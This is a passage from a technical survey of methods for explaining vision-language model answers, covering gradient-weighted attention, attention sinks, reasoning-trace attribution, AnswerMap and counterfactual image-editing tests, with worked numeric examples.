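Over all examples, the saliency model matched the human attention maps far better than either VQA model did. Much of its success came from the middle of the photo, where people tend to look and which questions tend to be about. Its maps correlated at 0.88 with a map that marks only the centre, while the human maps correlated at 0.46. When Das and colleagues removed every human map that correlated positively with the centre map, both VQA models matched the remaining human maps better than the saliency model did.

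The reversal is weaker evidence for the VQA models than it appears, because a map that favours the centre will almost inevitably do badly if the remaining examples are those in which people sharpened the edges of the photo. The best VQA model's 0.11 is a fairer measure of how much its maps followed the question as people did, but it is small and, like any comparison with human maps, measures only plausibility.

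### Weighting attention by its effect on the answer

Raw attention weights do not show whether a region raised the answer's score, lowered it or made no difference. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, address this by combining each weight with its gradient, the rate at which the answer's score changes as the weight changes. They then follow the result through all the layers.

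For a model such as LXMERT, the method keeps four tables of relevance scores. $R^{tt}$ records how much each word depends on each word, $R^{ii}$ how much each image region depends on each region, $R^{ti}$ how much each word depends on each region, and $R^{it}$ how much each region depends on each word. Before the first attention layer, each word or region token contains only its own information, so $R^{tt}$ and $R^{ii}$ start as identity matrices, and $R^{ti}$ and $R^{it}$ start as zeros.

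At each attention layer, the method computes

$$\bar{A} = \text{mean over heads of } (\nabla A \odot A)^{+}.$$

Here $A$ holds one head's attention weights, $\nabla A$ holds their gradients, and $\odot$ multiplies the two entry by entry. The plus sign sets negative products to zero. Suppose the word "bus" has attention of 0.3 on one region and 0.7 on another, with gradients of 2.0 and 0.1. The products are 0.6 and 0.07, so the less attended region has more than eight times the relevance of the other. Each product is a rough estimate of how far the answer's score would fall if that weight went to zero.

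Self-attention among the words mixes information that the words already hold, including anything they took from the image earlier. The update rules are

$$R^{tt} \leftarrow R^{tt} + \bar{A}R^{tt}, \qquad R^{ti} \leftarrow R^{ti} + \bar{A}R^{ti}.$$

Each rule adds to the old table to allow for the skip connection. When the words take information from the image through cross-attention, the rules become

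$$R^{ti} \leftarrow R^{ti} + (\bar{R}^{tt})^{\top}\bar{A}\,\bar{R}^{ii}, \qquad R^{tt} \leftarrow R^{tt} + \bar{A}R^{it}.$$

The first rule accounts for mixing that has already happened among the words and among the regions. $\bar{R}$ is a rescaled table in which the information a token has gathered from other tokens counts as much in total as its own. The rule for $R^{tt}$ covers information that travelled from the words into the image and now comes back. The rules for the image side are the same, with $t$ and $i$ swapped.

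LXMERT bases its answer on a special classification token at the start of the text. That token's row in $R^{tt}$ shows how much each word mattered to the answer, and its row in $R^{ti}$ shows the same for each image region. In the small example, suppose the first layer is the cross-attention layer just described, so the row for "bus" in $R^{ti}$ becomes 0.6 and 0.07. The classification token takes nothing from the image in that layer, but in the next layer it attends to "bus" with a gradient-weighted attention of 0.5. Its row in $R^{ti}$ then becomes 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 and 0.5 × 0.07 = 0.035, which links the answer to a region that the token never attended to directly.

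Chefer and colleagues ran deletion tests on 10,000 random examples from the VQA validation set, removing image regions or words in order of relevance and recording how accuracy changed. LXMERT kept most of its accuracy after losing more than 80% of the image regions when the least relevant were removed first, but its accuracy fell steeply when the most relevant were removed first. On image regions, the method clearly beat raw attention, Grad-CAM (which uses gradients at the last attention layer) and attention rollout (which combines the attention maps of successive layers without using gradients). On words, it did about as well as an earlier, more cumbersome method by the same researchers. This is unsurprising, because the two methods differ mainly in how they treat cross-attention.

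They also used the method to outline objects that a detection model had found. It reached an average precision of 13.1, compared with 7.2 for their earlier method, 5.6 for raw attention and 0.1 for rollout. The scoring was lenient and left out small objects, so the ranking of the methods is more informative than the scores.

Evidence from text classification independently supports using gradients. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) describes an experiment in which Serrano and Smith removed words and observed how soon the model's decision flipped. Attention multiplied by its gradient predicted the important words better than attention alone.

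Chefer's method sets negative products to zero, which removes evidence against the answer from the map. A patch of blue paint that made "red" less likely, for example, would not appear. The method also relies on gradients, which measure the effect of very small changes, and this can differ from the effect of removing a whole region.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Two papers in 2019 disagreed about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied models for a range of text tasks and found that the weights often did not correlate with gradient-based measures of each word's importance. They also found that very different weights could lead to the same prediction. They concluded that standard attention should not be treated as an explanation.

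Different attention weights can give the same prediction. Suppose a model that rates film reviews gives "brilliant" and "moving" the same value, +1. The weighted average is 1 whether the weights are 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.1 and 0.9. An attention map would highlight "brilliant" in the first case and "moving" in the second, and the prediction gives no reason to prefer either map.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the finding about correlation but reject the argument from alternative weights. Their main objection is that Jain and Wallace searched for new weights separately for each text and inserted them into a finished model, so no trained model had produced those weights. An average review in the IMDb film dataset has 179 tokens, which leaves many ways to set the weights and reach the same score. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that attention can be *an*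 explanation without being the only one. The correlation finding they accept has a weakness too, because it takes the other measures as the standard, and *Order in the Court* (2021) reports that explanation methods tend to disagree.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then ran their own tests on models with a single attention layer. They first gave every word equal weight. This lowered the F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) by less than 0.01 on two news datasets. Attention contributed almost nothing there, so changing it could not reveal much. For diagnosing diabetes from hospital notes, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They also retrained the same models from different random starting points and found that for some data the weights varied considerably without any adversary.

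In their most demanding test, they trained a complete model to copy the original's predictions while making its attention weights as different from the original's as possible. On IMDb, one such model had very different weights but scored 0.906, against 0.902 for the original. Jain and Wallace were therefore right that alternative weights exist, at least on some tasks.

But the alternative weights were less useful when Wiegreffe and Pinter supplied them to a simple network that processes each word without its context. On IMDb, this network scored 0.905 with the original model's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative weights. The anaemia dataset was an exception. There the alternative weights did as well as the original ones, but they were also more similar to them.

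The two papers' results are compatible, despite their titles. Trained attention weights contain information about which words matter for a task, and that information helps another model. But the weights do not identify which words a particular prediction depended on, as a faithful explanation must, because different weights can accompany the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that their results should caution anyone who wants one true explanation from attention. The experiments used a single attention layer, whereas a vision-language model has dozens of layers and many heads, so more steps separate any one weight from the answer.

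### Attention sinks

Attention sinks can also make the attention maps of vision-language models misleading. A sink is a token that draws a large share of attention whatever the question is. Language models usually have one in their text, and a vision-language model inherits it from the language model inside it. In many vision-language models, a few image tokens are also sinks, so a map may be brightest on a patch of empty wall.

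In *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) examined ten open-weight models on questions about small details in large photos. They counted an image token as a sink if it drew at least 100 times an equal share of attention and lay outside the object the question was about. At the layer where sinks were strongest, they held between about a quarter and four fifths of the attention on the image in seven of the models, and at most 12% in the other three.

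The share of image attention that sinks hold seems to depend more on the language model than on the image encoder. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B use the same image encoder with different language models, and sinks hold 2% of image attention in the first and 24% in the second. Zhang and colleagues traced the cause to the keys, the vectors that determine how strongly a token attracts attention. An image sink's key points in nearly the same direction as the text sink's key. In a test on only 20 images, they gave eight random image tokens the text sink's key, and those tokens drew 91% to 97% of the image attention, compared with at most 9% when given a random key of the same length.

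A sink can then be removed by editing its key:

$$k_j \leftarrow k_j - \left(\langle k_j, \hat{u}\rangle - \text{median}\,\langle k, \hat{u}\rangle\right)\hat{u}.$$

The vector $\hat{u}$ is the direction of the text sink's key, and $\langle k_j, \hat{u}\rangle$ is how far image token $j$'s key extends along it. If a sink's key extends 8 units along $\hat{u}$ and the median for the image is 0.5, the edit subtracts 7.5 units in that direction and leaves the rest of the key unchanged.

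In InternVL3.5-8B, the most-attended image token never lay on the object in question before the edit, but it did in 72% of images afterwards. The edit left 94% of answers unchanged, and accuracy fell from 71% to 68%. The object became the brightest part of the map because the attention on the image sinks went back to the text sink, not because the object gained any. The improvement was smaller in other models. The brightest token landed on the object in 47% of images for Qwen3-VL-8B and only 16% for Pixtral-12B, so a cleaned map can still be wrong most of the time.

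The answers survive because an attention layer multiplies each weight by a value vector, and the value vectors of these sinks are small. A sink with weight 0.6 and a value vector of length 0.05 adds 0.03 to the output, while a region with weight 0.1 and a value vector of length 1 adds 0.1. Zhang and colleagues found that sinks with 29% to 77% of the image attention supplied only 3% to 16% of the size of the attention output. Likewise, in fusion models that learn one weight per modality, a large weight on a small vector adds little. This may also be why gradients help. The gradient of an attention weight depends on the value vector it multiplies, so Chefer's method should give little relevance to a sink whose value vector is close to zero.

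Gemma-4 is an exception. Most of its layers attend only within a sliding window, so with a large image the question is too far from the text sink to attend to it. A few image tokens act as sinks instead and draw 63% to 81% of the image attention in those layers. Their value vectors are of ordinary size, so they do affect the output. Editing their keys changed the model's output without cleaning up the attention map. The edit also lowered accuracy in two of the smallest models, in one case from 68% to 61%, because it altered tokens that were not strong sinks.

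Some sinks also carry information about the image. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes sinks that arise in the language model from those that arise earlier, in the image encoder. In the older model LLaVA-v1.5-7B, each encoder sink drew about seven times as much attention as an ordinary image token. When Luo and colleagues converted tokens from photos of cats into words, the encoder sinks gave words much more strongly related to "cat" than other tokens did. Keeping only these sinks worked well for questions about a simple image as a whole, while removing them helped with questions about detail. An encoder sink may sit on a blank part of the photo but summarise the whole scene. The attention map then misleads about the location, even though the model has used the token.

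Sinks also depend on the layer. Song and Yoo (2026), in *SAGE*, gave a model one café photo with three different prompts. Early and late layers concentrated on nearly the same spots every time. In the middle layers, attention moved to the menu board for a question about the price of an espresso and to the clock for a question about the time. Averaging over all layers would have hidden this. However, *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) reports that deep layers are the ones that concentrate on the relevant evidence, so no single layer is a safe choice for every model.

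### Alternatives to raw maps

Another difficulty is that many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. An image region may then affect the answer through the reasoning, even if the model gives that region almost no attention when it produces the answer. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced VTRACE to follow these indirect routes.

VTRACE first estimates how much each token contributes directly to each later token. It uses the attention weights together with the value vectors, so a large weight on an empty vector counts for little. It also subtracts the average image vector from every image token and the average text vector from every text token, which leaves what is distinctive about each one. The results form a matrix $\hat{W}$. VTRACE then adds up all the routes from one token to another:

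$$R = \gamma\hat{W} + \gamma^2\hat{W}^2 + \gamma^3\hat{W}^3 + \dots = (I - \gamma\hat{W})^{-1} - I.$$

The first term holds direct contributions, the second holds routes through one intermediate token, and so on, while $\gamma$ sets the weight of longer routes. Suppose a region contributes 0.02 directly to the answer, 0.3 to the word "wearing" in the reasoning and 0.2 to the word "badge", and these words contribute 0.4 and 0.5 to the answer. With $\gamma = 1$, the total is 0.02 + (0.3 × 0.4) + (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.24, twelve times the direct contribution. In a real example from Yuan and colleagues, direct attribution ranked an officer's cap 164th among 176 image patches. Following only the strongest route raised it to 51st, and adding up all routes raised it to 2nd.

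The last step puts the scores for words and image patches on one scale. VTRACE blanks the image, the text, and then both, and measures how much the response's log-probability drops each time. It uses these drops in the two-input Shapley calculation, then rescales the image scores so that the two modalities' totals match their Shapley values. The result therefore depends on what replaces the missing input, here a padding token.

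Across six benchmarks, VTRACE did better than seven other methods, including attention rollout, in tests that removed or restored tokens in order of their scores. When Yuan and colleagues ranked words and patches together, the average deletion score (lower is better) was 0.187. Removing the indirect routes raised it to 0.273, while removing the rescaling raised it only to 0.200, so most of the benefit came from tracing the reasoning. VTRACE also worked about as well on wrong answers as on right ones, which matters for investigating errors. These tests measured the likelihood of the whole response, including the reasoning, so they do not isolate the evidence for the final answer.

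*AnswerMap* (2026) doesn't use attention. It cuts the photo into eight rows and eight columns and shows each strip to the model separately, asking whether the strip contains what the user asked about. Each cell's score is the probability of "yes" for its row multiplied by the probability of "yes" for its column. If the model gives 0.9 for a row and 0.8 for a column, the cell where they cross scores 0.72. The whole map takes 16 runs, compared with 65 for blanking the 64 cells one at a time. The method needs only the probabilities of the first output token, so it also works on closed models, and the paper includes maps from GPT-6-sol.

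The paper uses two tests to compare AnswerMap with other methods, mainly on Qwen3-VL-4B. The first has the model point at an object and measures how often the map ranks the chosen cell above a random one. The second greys out the eight highest-scoring cells and counts how many correct answers change.

| Method | Ranks the model's chosen point above a random cell (chance = 0.50) | Correct answers changed by deletion, questions about text in photos (%) |
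| --- | --- | --- |
| AnswerMap | 0.82 | 53.4 |
| Blanking one cell at a time | 0.65 | 48.8 |
| Chefer's method | 0.66 | 36.8 |
| Attention, best layer | 0.38 | 18.8 |
| Random | 0.49 | 8.2 |

Combining a 3 × 3 grid with a 5 × 5 grid raised the first figure to 0.85 with the same amount of compute. Attention's very poor result is partly specific to the model. On Qwen3-VL-8B, attention did better than chance, at 0.63. Zhang and colleagues found that 73% of the image attention in Qwen3-VL-4B went to sinks, and the comparison did not include a map with the sinks removed.

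If two objects match the question, AnswerMap also highlights the two empty cells where their rows and columns cross. A more fundamental problem is that each score comes from a new question about an isolated strip, so it shows where the model can recognise the object, which may not be where the model got its original answer. The deletion results suggest that the two often coincide, but on that test the simpler method of blanking one cell at a time came close to AnswerMap on Qwen3-VL-4B and almost tied with it on three other models.

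### What an attention map can be used for

An attention map is a poor guide to whether an answer is right. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) tested the common belief that a sharply focused map indicates a trustworthy answer. In three families of models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, the correlation between focus and correctness was 0.001. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (2026) reports that a classifier using 11 features of the attention map predicted correctness only 52% to 55% of the time. In a separate test, a more complex classifier found some signal, but not a strong one.

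Where the attention falls is more informative than how concentrated it is. In *Large Vision-Language Models Get Lost in Attention* (2026), regions relevant to the question accounted for 13.1% of the attention-based interaction between image patches when the answer was right, and 4.2% when it was wrong. But computing that figure requires knowing in advance which regions are relevant. *Seeing but Not Believing* also found that models can attend to the right evidence and still answer wrongly.

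Attention maps are more useful for choosing where to zoom in. When a model became uncertain, Zhang and colleagues had it crop the part of the photo it attended to most and add the enlarged crop to its reasoning. With Qwen3-VL-8B, crops from the raw map missed the object in 78% of cases, compared with 10% for crops from the cleaned map. Across the models and benchmarks where they compared the two, crops from cleaned maps raised accuracy by an average of 4.1 points, and crops from raw maps by 2.9. The map does not have to be a faithful explanation for this to work, because a crop can improve accuracy regardless of how the model reached its first answer.

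Researchers can also use attention maps to choose which regions to test. Mann and colleagues found that masking the 30% of patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8 to 11 points, even though the map's focus did not predict whether answers were correct. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) reports a much larger effect for a model with a component trained to locate evidence. Masking the regions this component attended to lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 36.5%, while masking the same number of random regions lowered it only to 77.7%, so for that model and task, the map identified regions that the answers depended on.

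An engineer can also leave the photo intact and set the attention weights between chosen tokens to zero as the model runs, which shows whether it can still answer without those connections. But *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that a drop in performance does not show that the model normally uses them. The paper instead runs the model on a second, altered input and copies the internal vectors for selected tokens from that run into the original one. If copying the vectors for the bus from a photo of a blue bus changes the answer from "red" to "blue", those vectors carried the colour that determined the answer.

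## Changing the input to see what would change the answer

Testing an edited photo or question only requires running the model again, so it works on closed models, unlike copying internal vectors from one run to another, which requires access to the model's internals. If recolouring the bus blue in the photo changes the answer to "blue", the result is a counterfactual explanation, which states what the model would have answered had the bus been blue. An attention map can mark the bus, but it can't show whether its colour, shape or position mattered.

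### The smallest change that flips the output

Let $f$ be the model, $v$ the photo and $t$ the question. A counterfactual explanation is the solution to

$$\min_{(v',\,t') \in \mathcal{R}} \; d_v(v, v') + \lambda\, d_t(t, t') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(v', t') \neq f(v, t).$$

The functions $d_v$ and $d_t$ measure how much the photo and the question change, and $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of realistic pairs of photos and questions. To ask why the model answered "red" rather than "blue", one replaces the last condition with $f(v', t') = \text{"blue"}$.

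The change must be small, because swapping in an unrelated photo of a blue bus would explain nothing. It must also be realistic, because a computer can usually find a faint pattern of pixels, invisible to people, that makes a network output "blue". Finding such a pattern reveals something about the network, but not which part of the scene mattered. The weight $\lambda$ has no natural value, because nothing in the problem determines whether repainting a bus is a bigger change than replacing the word "bus" with "car". Most studies avoid choosing $\lambda$ by editing only one input.

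In *Question-Conditioned Counterfactual Image Generation for VQA*, Pan, Goyal and Lee (2019) trained a network to produce such edits for a VQA model. Training penalised edits that kept the original answer, changed many pixels, or produced images that a second network could tell apart from real photos. The edits lowered the VQA model's accuracy from 72.6% to 34.0% on "what color" questions, but only from 64.3% to 57.6% over all questions, so they worked mainly for colour. Even on colour questions, the network often changed too much. When the question was about an old man's shirt, it recoloured a woman's shirt as well. Another edit changed the model's answer about whether a skateboard was plastic, although people still gave the original answer. Without careful tuning, the network tended to change the VQA model's answers by adding artefacts such as superimposed dog faces.

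### Written counterfactuals and counterfactual training

Some counterfactual explanations are sentences. Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2018) trained a model to state which evidence for an alternative class was missing from an image, for example that a bird is not a cardinal because it has no crest. Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, point out that the sentence may not be faithful to the classifier, because a separately trained model writes it. The bird may have no crest, but the classifier may never have used crests. Adding a crest to the photo and running the classifier again would test whether the crest affects its answer.

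Researchers also use "counterfactual" for ways of training less biased models. Chen and colleagues (2020) mask the objects or words that matter most to an answer and train the model on the altered examples, so that it relies less on language priors. *COIN* (Boukhers, Hartmann and Jürjens, 2022) lists this among methods that make VQA models interpretable, but the training produces a different model and doesn't explain any particular answer.

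Niu and colleagues (2021) estimate how much the question alone contributes to the model's scores and subtract that. As a simplified example, suppose the question alone gives "tennis" 0.5 and "skiing" 0.1, and the question and photo together give them 0.6 and 0.4. Subtracting leaves 0.1 and 0.3, so the answer changes from "tennis" to "skiing". The method uses a counterfactual (what the model would have output without the photo) to correct the answer, but it doesn't show the user what in the photo supported the new one.

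Recent training methods use edits that would also suit explanation. *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026) takes a multiple-choice question, picks a wrong option that a single local edit could make true, and has an image editor make that edit, which succeeded for 4,396 of 5,079 samples. *Evidence-RL* (2026) neutralises either the relevant region or matched regions elsewhere, and compares how far the model's support for its response falls in each case. An explanation could use the same comparison to separate the effect of losing evidence from the general disturbance that any edit causes.

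### Changes a person could make

Someone affected by a decision may want to know what they could do to get a different one. Researchers call such actions recourse. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2021) argue that an ordinary counterfactual explanation is a poor guide to action because it changes some features and holds the others fixed, while in life changing one feature can change others.

Suppose a lender approves a loan when income plus twice savings, in thousands of dollars, reaches 100. An applicant with an income of 50 and savings of 20 scores 90. In a counterfactual that changes only income, the applicant must earn $10,000 more. But if the applicant saves a fifth of any extra income, each extra $1,000 adds 1.4 to the score, and earning about $7,100 more is enough. A counterfactual can also recommend too small a change, if that change makes some other feature worse.

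Recourse therefore looks for the cheapest action $a$ that changes the decision:

$$\min_{a} \; \text{cost}(a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x_a) \neq f(x).$$

Here $x$ is the person's present data and $x_a$ is what the data would become after the action. Computing $x_a$ requires a causal model of how the features affect one another, and such a model is often missing or uncertain.

With a fusion model, one action may change several of the model's inputs. Erasing a shadow from a chest X-ray might flip a prediction of pneumonia, but a patient can't edit the X-ray. Treating the infection would eventually change both the X-ray and the clinical notes. The edits to VQA photos in the rest of this section explain a model's behaviour but don't offer recourse.

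### Running the test

The first step is to choose what to change, either by working out from the question what ought to matter or by starting from the model's own explanation. Ding, Vasa and colleagues (2026), in *EDCT-Bench*, ask a vision-language model to explain its answer, then use a language model to extract the objects and attributes it cites. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) instead has a separate model pick a small object that an editor could remove.

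A generative image editor then makes the change from a written instruction. Such editors may alter other things too, so the next step is to check the result. Ding and colleagues locate the target object, align the two images and count changed pixels. They accept an edit if more than 10% of the pixels in the target region changed and fewer than 30% of those outside it did. The second limit is loose, since an edit could change more than a quarter of the background and still pass.

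*Counterfactual Tests* rejects an edit if more than 20% of all pixels changed, or if less than half of the changed area lies on the intended object. 35.5% of the candidates from one dataset and 41.1% from another passed all its filters. Those that passed are photos with a compact, separable object, so the results may not hold for cluttered scenes.

Even an edit that passes can change an answer for reasons other than the object's removal. As a control, *Counterfactual Tests* told the editor to reproduce 500 photos without removing anything. When Qwen3.5-9B answered first and explained afterwards, its top answer changed for 3.6% of the reproduced photos and 9.4% of those with an object removed. When it reasoned before answering, the figures were 8.0% and 13.8%. Removal added 5.8 percentage points in both settings, but when the model reasoned first, reproduction alone changed more than half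 as many answers as removal did.

The last step is to record the answer, preferably with its probabilities. *Counterfactual Tests* measures the shift between the old probabilities $p_k$ and the new ones $q_k$ as

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - q_k|.$$

If changing the input lowers the probability of "red" from 0.9 to 0.6 and raises that of "blue" from 0.1 to 0.4, the shift is 0.3. The answer is still "red", so recording only changes in the answer would miss this shift.

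The test can show different things depending on how the input is edited. For example, a model might answer "red" when asked "What colour is the bus?" about a photo of a red bus and a blue car.

| Edit | If the answer changes | If the answer stays "red" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paint the bus blue | A change to "blue" shows that the answer depended on the bus's colour | The model may be using a language prior or another red object |
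| Remove the bus | Something about the bus mattered, but not necessarily its colour | The model can produce "red" without the bus |
| Ask "Which colour is the bus?" | The model is sensitive to wording that doesn't affect the meaning | The answer is stable under this rewording, which shows nothing about the photo |
| Ask about the car | A change to "blue" suggests that the model uses the noun to select a vehicle | The model may be ignoring which vehicle the question names |

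Recolouring the bus in the image gives the most direct evidence of whether the model's answer depends on colour. Removing the bus also removes its shape and the object the question refers to.

Rewording a question can expose a different fault, dependence on phrasing. *Towards Causal VQA* (Agarwal, Shetty and Fritz, 2019) cites a case from Shah and colleagues in which a model answered "yes" to "Is it safe to turn left?" and "no" to "Can one safely turn left?" An explanation of the first answer that mentioned only the road would leave out this dependence.

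### Swapping regions between photos

Before image editors were good enough, researchers looked for simpler kinds of change. Goyal, Wu and colleagues copied regions from a second image that the model already assigned to the alternative class. They worked with image classifiers, so there was no question to hold fixed. Their method divides each image into a grid and replaces cells of the first image's features, $h(I)$, with cells from the second's, $h(I')$:

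$$h(I^*) = (\mathbf{1} - \mathbf{a}) \circ h(I) + \mathbf{a} \circ P\,h(I').$$

The vector $\mathbf{a}$ has a 1 for each cell to replace and a 0 for each cell to keep, and $P$ rearranges the second image's cells so that any cell can go in any position. The smallest counterfactual uses the fewest 1s in $\mathbf{a}$ that give the alternative class.

Checking every combination of swaps would take too long, so the method makes one swap at a time. For bird photos with a 7 × 7 grid, it tries all 49 × 49 = 2,401 swaps and keeps the one that most raises the probability of the alternative class. It repeats this until the prediction changes, which took an average of 5.3 swaps when the alternative was a similar species and 7.4 when it was a random one. Because the search is greedy, it may miss a smaller set of swaps that would also change the prediction.

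The chosen cells lay on the bird 97% of the time, but the two cells in a swap showed the same body part only 20% of the time. In one case, the method replaced a bird's head with another bird's long legs. Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Making Heads or Tails*, require both regions to contain the same part, and report explanations that are 27% more semantically consistent. *Semantic Prioritization in Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) also criticises an earlier method for choosing regions by similarity without considering the target object. These constraints make explanations easier to understand, but they can hide how little a network relies on anatomy. A developer would want to know if replacing a head with legs really does change the prediction.

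Goyal and colleagues call their explanations faithful by design because the swaps use the classifier's own features. That is true of the swap, but the picture people see, with one bird's beak pasted onto another, is only an illustration that the classifier never processes.

They also tested whether the explanations could teach people to distinguish two bird species. Graduate students scored 78.8% after counterfactual feedback, 74.3% after feedback from Grad-CAM heat maps and 71.1% after learning only that they had been wrong. With 26 participants, the advantage over Grad-CAM reached only 51% confidence, which is almost no evidence that counterfactuals teach better than heat maps. For VQA, *Improving Users' Mental Model with Attention-directed Counterfactual Edits* (2021) found that controlled counterfactual examples gave users a better understanding of a system than random examples.

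### Removing objects

Agarwal, Shetty and Fritz edited VQA images on a large scale, removing objects that neither the question nor the answer mentioned, so the answer should have stayed the same. To limit damage to the photo, they removed an object only if its largest instance covered less than 10% of the image and it barely overlapped anything the question was about.

| Model | Accuracy on the original photos (%) | Answers changed by removing an irrelevant object (%) |
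| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic model without attention | 60.2 | 17.9 |
| Attention model | 70.3 | 7.9 |
| Modular model, which splits the question into steps | 66.0 | 6.5 |

Some of the changes are informative. When the glass vases were removed from a set of shelves, all three models stopped correctly answering that the shelves were glass, which suggests that they had taken "glass" from the vases. In another photo, removing a pink umbrella corrected the models' answers about the colour of a balloon.

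Three people checked 4,960 edited examples, all of which had changed at least one model's answer. For 91%, all three agreed that the original answer was still correct. So most of the changes were errors by the models, but this check doesn't rule out that the models were responding to traces of the editing. Agarwal and colleagues argue that an edit would almost never turn a wrong answer into the right one by accident, because the models choose among 3,000 answers. But their calculation assumes that an accidental change is equally likely to produce any of the 3,000. A yes-or-no question has only two plausible answers, so a slight disturbance could easily produce the right one.

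In a second experiment, they removed one of the objects that the question asked the model to count. The answer should have dropped by one, but for all three models it didn't in 78% to 81% of cases. The models were only 39% to 50% accurate on the original photos, so many of these failures started from a wrong count. Clearer evidence of a problem is that in 29% to 32% of all cases, the count was correct before the object was removed and incorrect afterward.

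### Generating a new photo

COIN, the method of Boukhers, Hartmann and Jürjens, extends Pan's image generator by limiting where it can make changes. It first uses Grad-CAM to make a map $M$ of the regions that most affected the VQA model's answer. It then blends the generated image $\hat{I}$ with the original $I$:

$$I' = M \odot \hat{I} + (1 - M) \odot I.$$

The map's value at each point is the fraction of the result that is generated there, so a value of 0.1 leaves the photo almost unchanged.

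Of 12,096 generated images, 37.8% changed the VQA model's answer. The rate was 38.1% for questions about colour and 25.5% for questions about shape. The shape edits usually failed as explanations even when they changed the answer, because the generator made barely visible changes or added artefacts that meant nothing to a person. In one case, it smeared a kite into the surrounding sky.

Boukhers and colleagues suggest that an unchanged answer is also informative, because it may show that the model is confident. It may equally show that the generator failed to find an edit that would change the answer, so an unsuccessful search proves very little. A successful counterfactual does prove that a certain change is enough to flip the answer.

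They also asked 94 people to judge a sample of the images. The change affected the object in question in only 50.1% of cases. In 32.2% it fell elsewhere, spilled onto other regions or covered only a small part of the object, and in the rest people couldn't tell. These errors come largely from the Grad-CAM map. If it marks only part of a large object, COIN edits only that part. People correctly identified the original photo in 67.2% of the pairs, so the edits were often visible but sometimes convincing.

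### Editing what the model cites

Today's image editors can change a shape or replace an object, which COIN could not do. In the first version of the test in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025) asked models 120 questions, edited the part of the image each explanation cited, and asked again. An edit scored 1 if the new answer was consistent with the change and the new explanation reflected it, for instance by no longer citing something the editor had removed. Otherwise it scored 0. Average scores ranged from 0.44 for Llama 3.2 Vision to 0.67 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

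The 2025 test was too strict because it assumed that altering a feature the explanation presents as decisive must change the output. If a model identifies a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen, it may reasonably give the same answer when the headlights are removed, because the tyres and windscreen still show that it is a car. The 2026 version accepts this, provided the new explanation no longer cites the headlights. In one real failure, a model identified a racket by its strings, the editor replaced the strings with a solid surface, and the model gave the same answer and still cited the strings.

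On the 300 image-question pairs of the 2026 benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Flash again scored highest of the six models, at 0.60, and the others scored between 0.44 and 0.57. All six did worst on questions about the three-dimensional arrangement of a scene. The scores depend partly on the language model that extracts the concepts and judges the results. Replacing Qwen3-235B with GPT-5.2 in that role lowered Gemini's score from about 0.60 to about 0.53, while changing the image editor made little difference.

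It is also hard to write an edit instruction that isolates one change. The 2025 prompt instructs the language model to alter only one key element, but one of its examples turns a male firefighter into a woman and also replaces the fire hose with a cello. If the model being explained then stopped answering "firefighter", nobody could tell which change was responsible. The 2026 version makes two edits in sequence, for example turning a traffic light green and then replacing a car with a bicycle, so the second result reflects both changes.

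### The smallest set of regions that keeps an answer

One can also turn the problem round and look for the smallest part of a photo that is enough to produce the answer. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, divide the photo into a set of regions $U$ and score a subset $S$ in two ways:

$$\text{Suff}(S) = f_y(x_S), \qquad \text{Necc}(S) = 1 - f_y(x_{U \setminus S}).$$

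Here $f_y$ is the probability of answer $y$, $x_S$ is the photo with everything except $S$ masked, and $x_{U \setminus S}$ is the photo with only $S$ masked. Sufficiency is high if the regions in $S$ produce the answer by themselves, and necessity is high if the answer disappears without them. In a photo with two red buses, for example, either bus alone may be sufficient for "red", but neither is necessary.

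*Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (2025) introduced EAGLE, which uses a greedy search that starts with no regions and repeatedly adds the one that most improves the score. Greedy search can miss regions that matter only in combination. Suppose regions A and B each give the answer a probability of 0.2 alone and 0.9 together, while region C gives it 0.4 alone and 0.5 with either A or B. Greedy search picks C first, so after two steps it reaches only 0.5 and misses the better pair. It is also slow. In Gu and colleagues' tests, greedy search needed roughly 4,100 to 4,250 runs of a vision-language model per image.

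Their alternative, TRACE, tests whole sets of regions of a fixed size. It samples many sets at random, keeps the highest-scoring ones, and makes their regions more likely to appear in the next round. The user has to choose the size in advance, and the result can vary from run to run.

Gu and colleagues used TRACE to correct answers in which models reported objects that weren't in the photo. Showing the model only the selected regions corrected 255 of 270 wrong answers from Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 288 of 300 from LLaVA-v1.5-7B. Two older methods corrected 68% to 73%, even though they could try a series of masks for each photo. But the search needs the correct answer as its target, so it can't detect wrong answers. A successful mask also doesn't show what caused the original error. If a model wrongly reports a cat, hiding everything that resembles one may change the answer to "no" without showing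 which hidden region caused the error.

### Ties, mismatched inputs and changes to both

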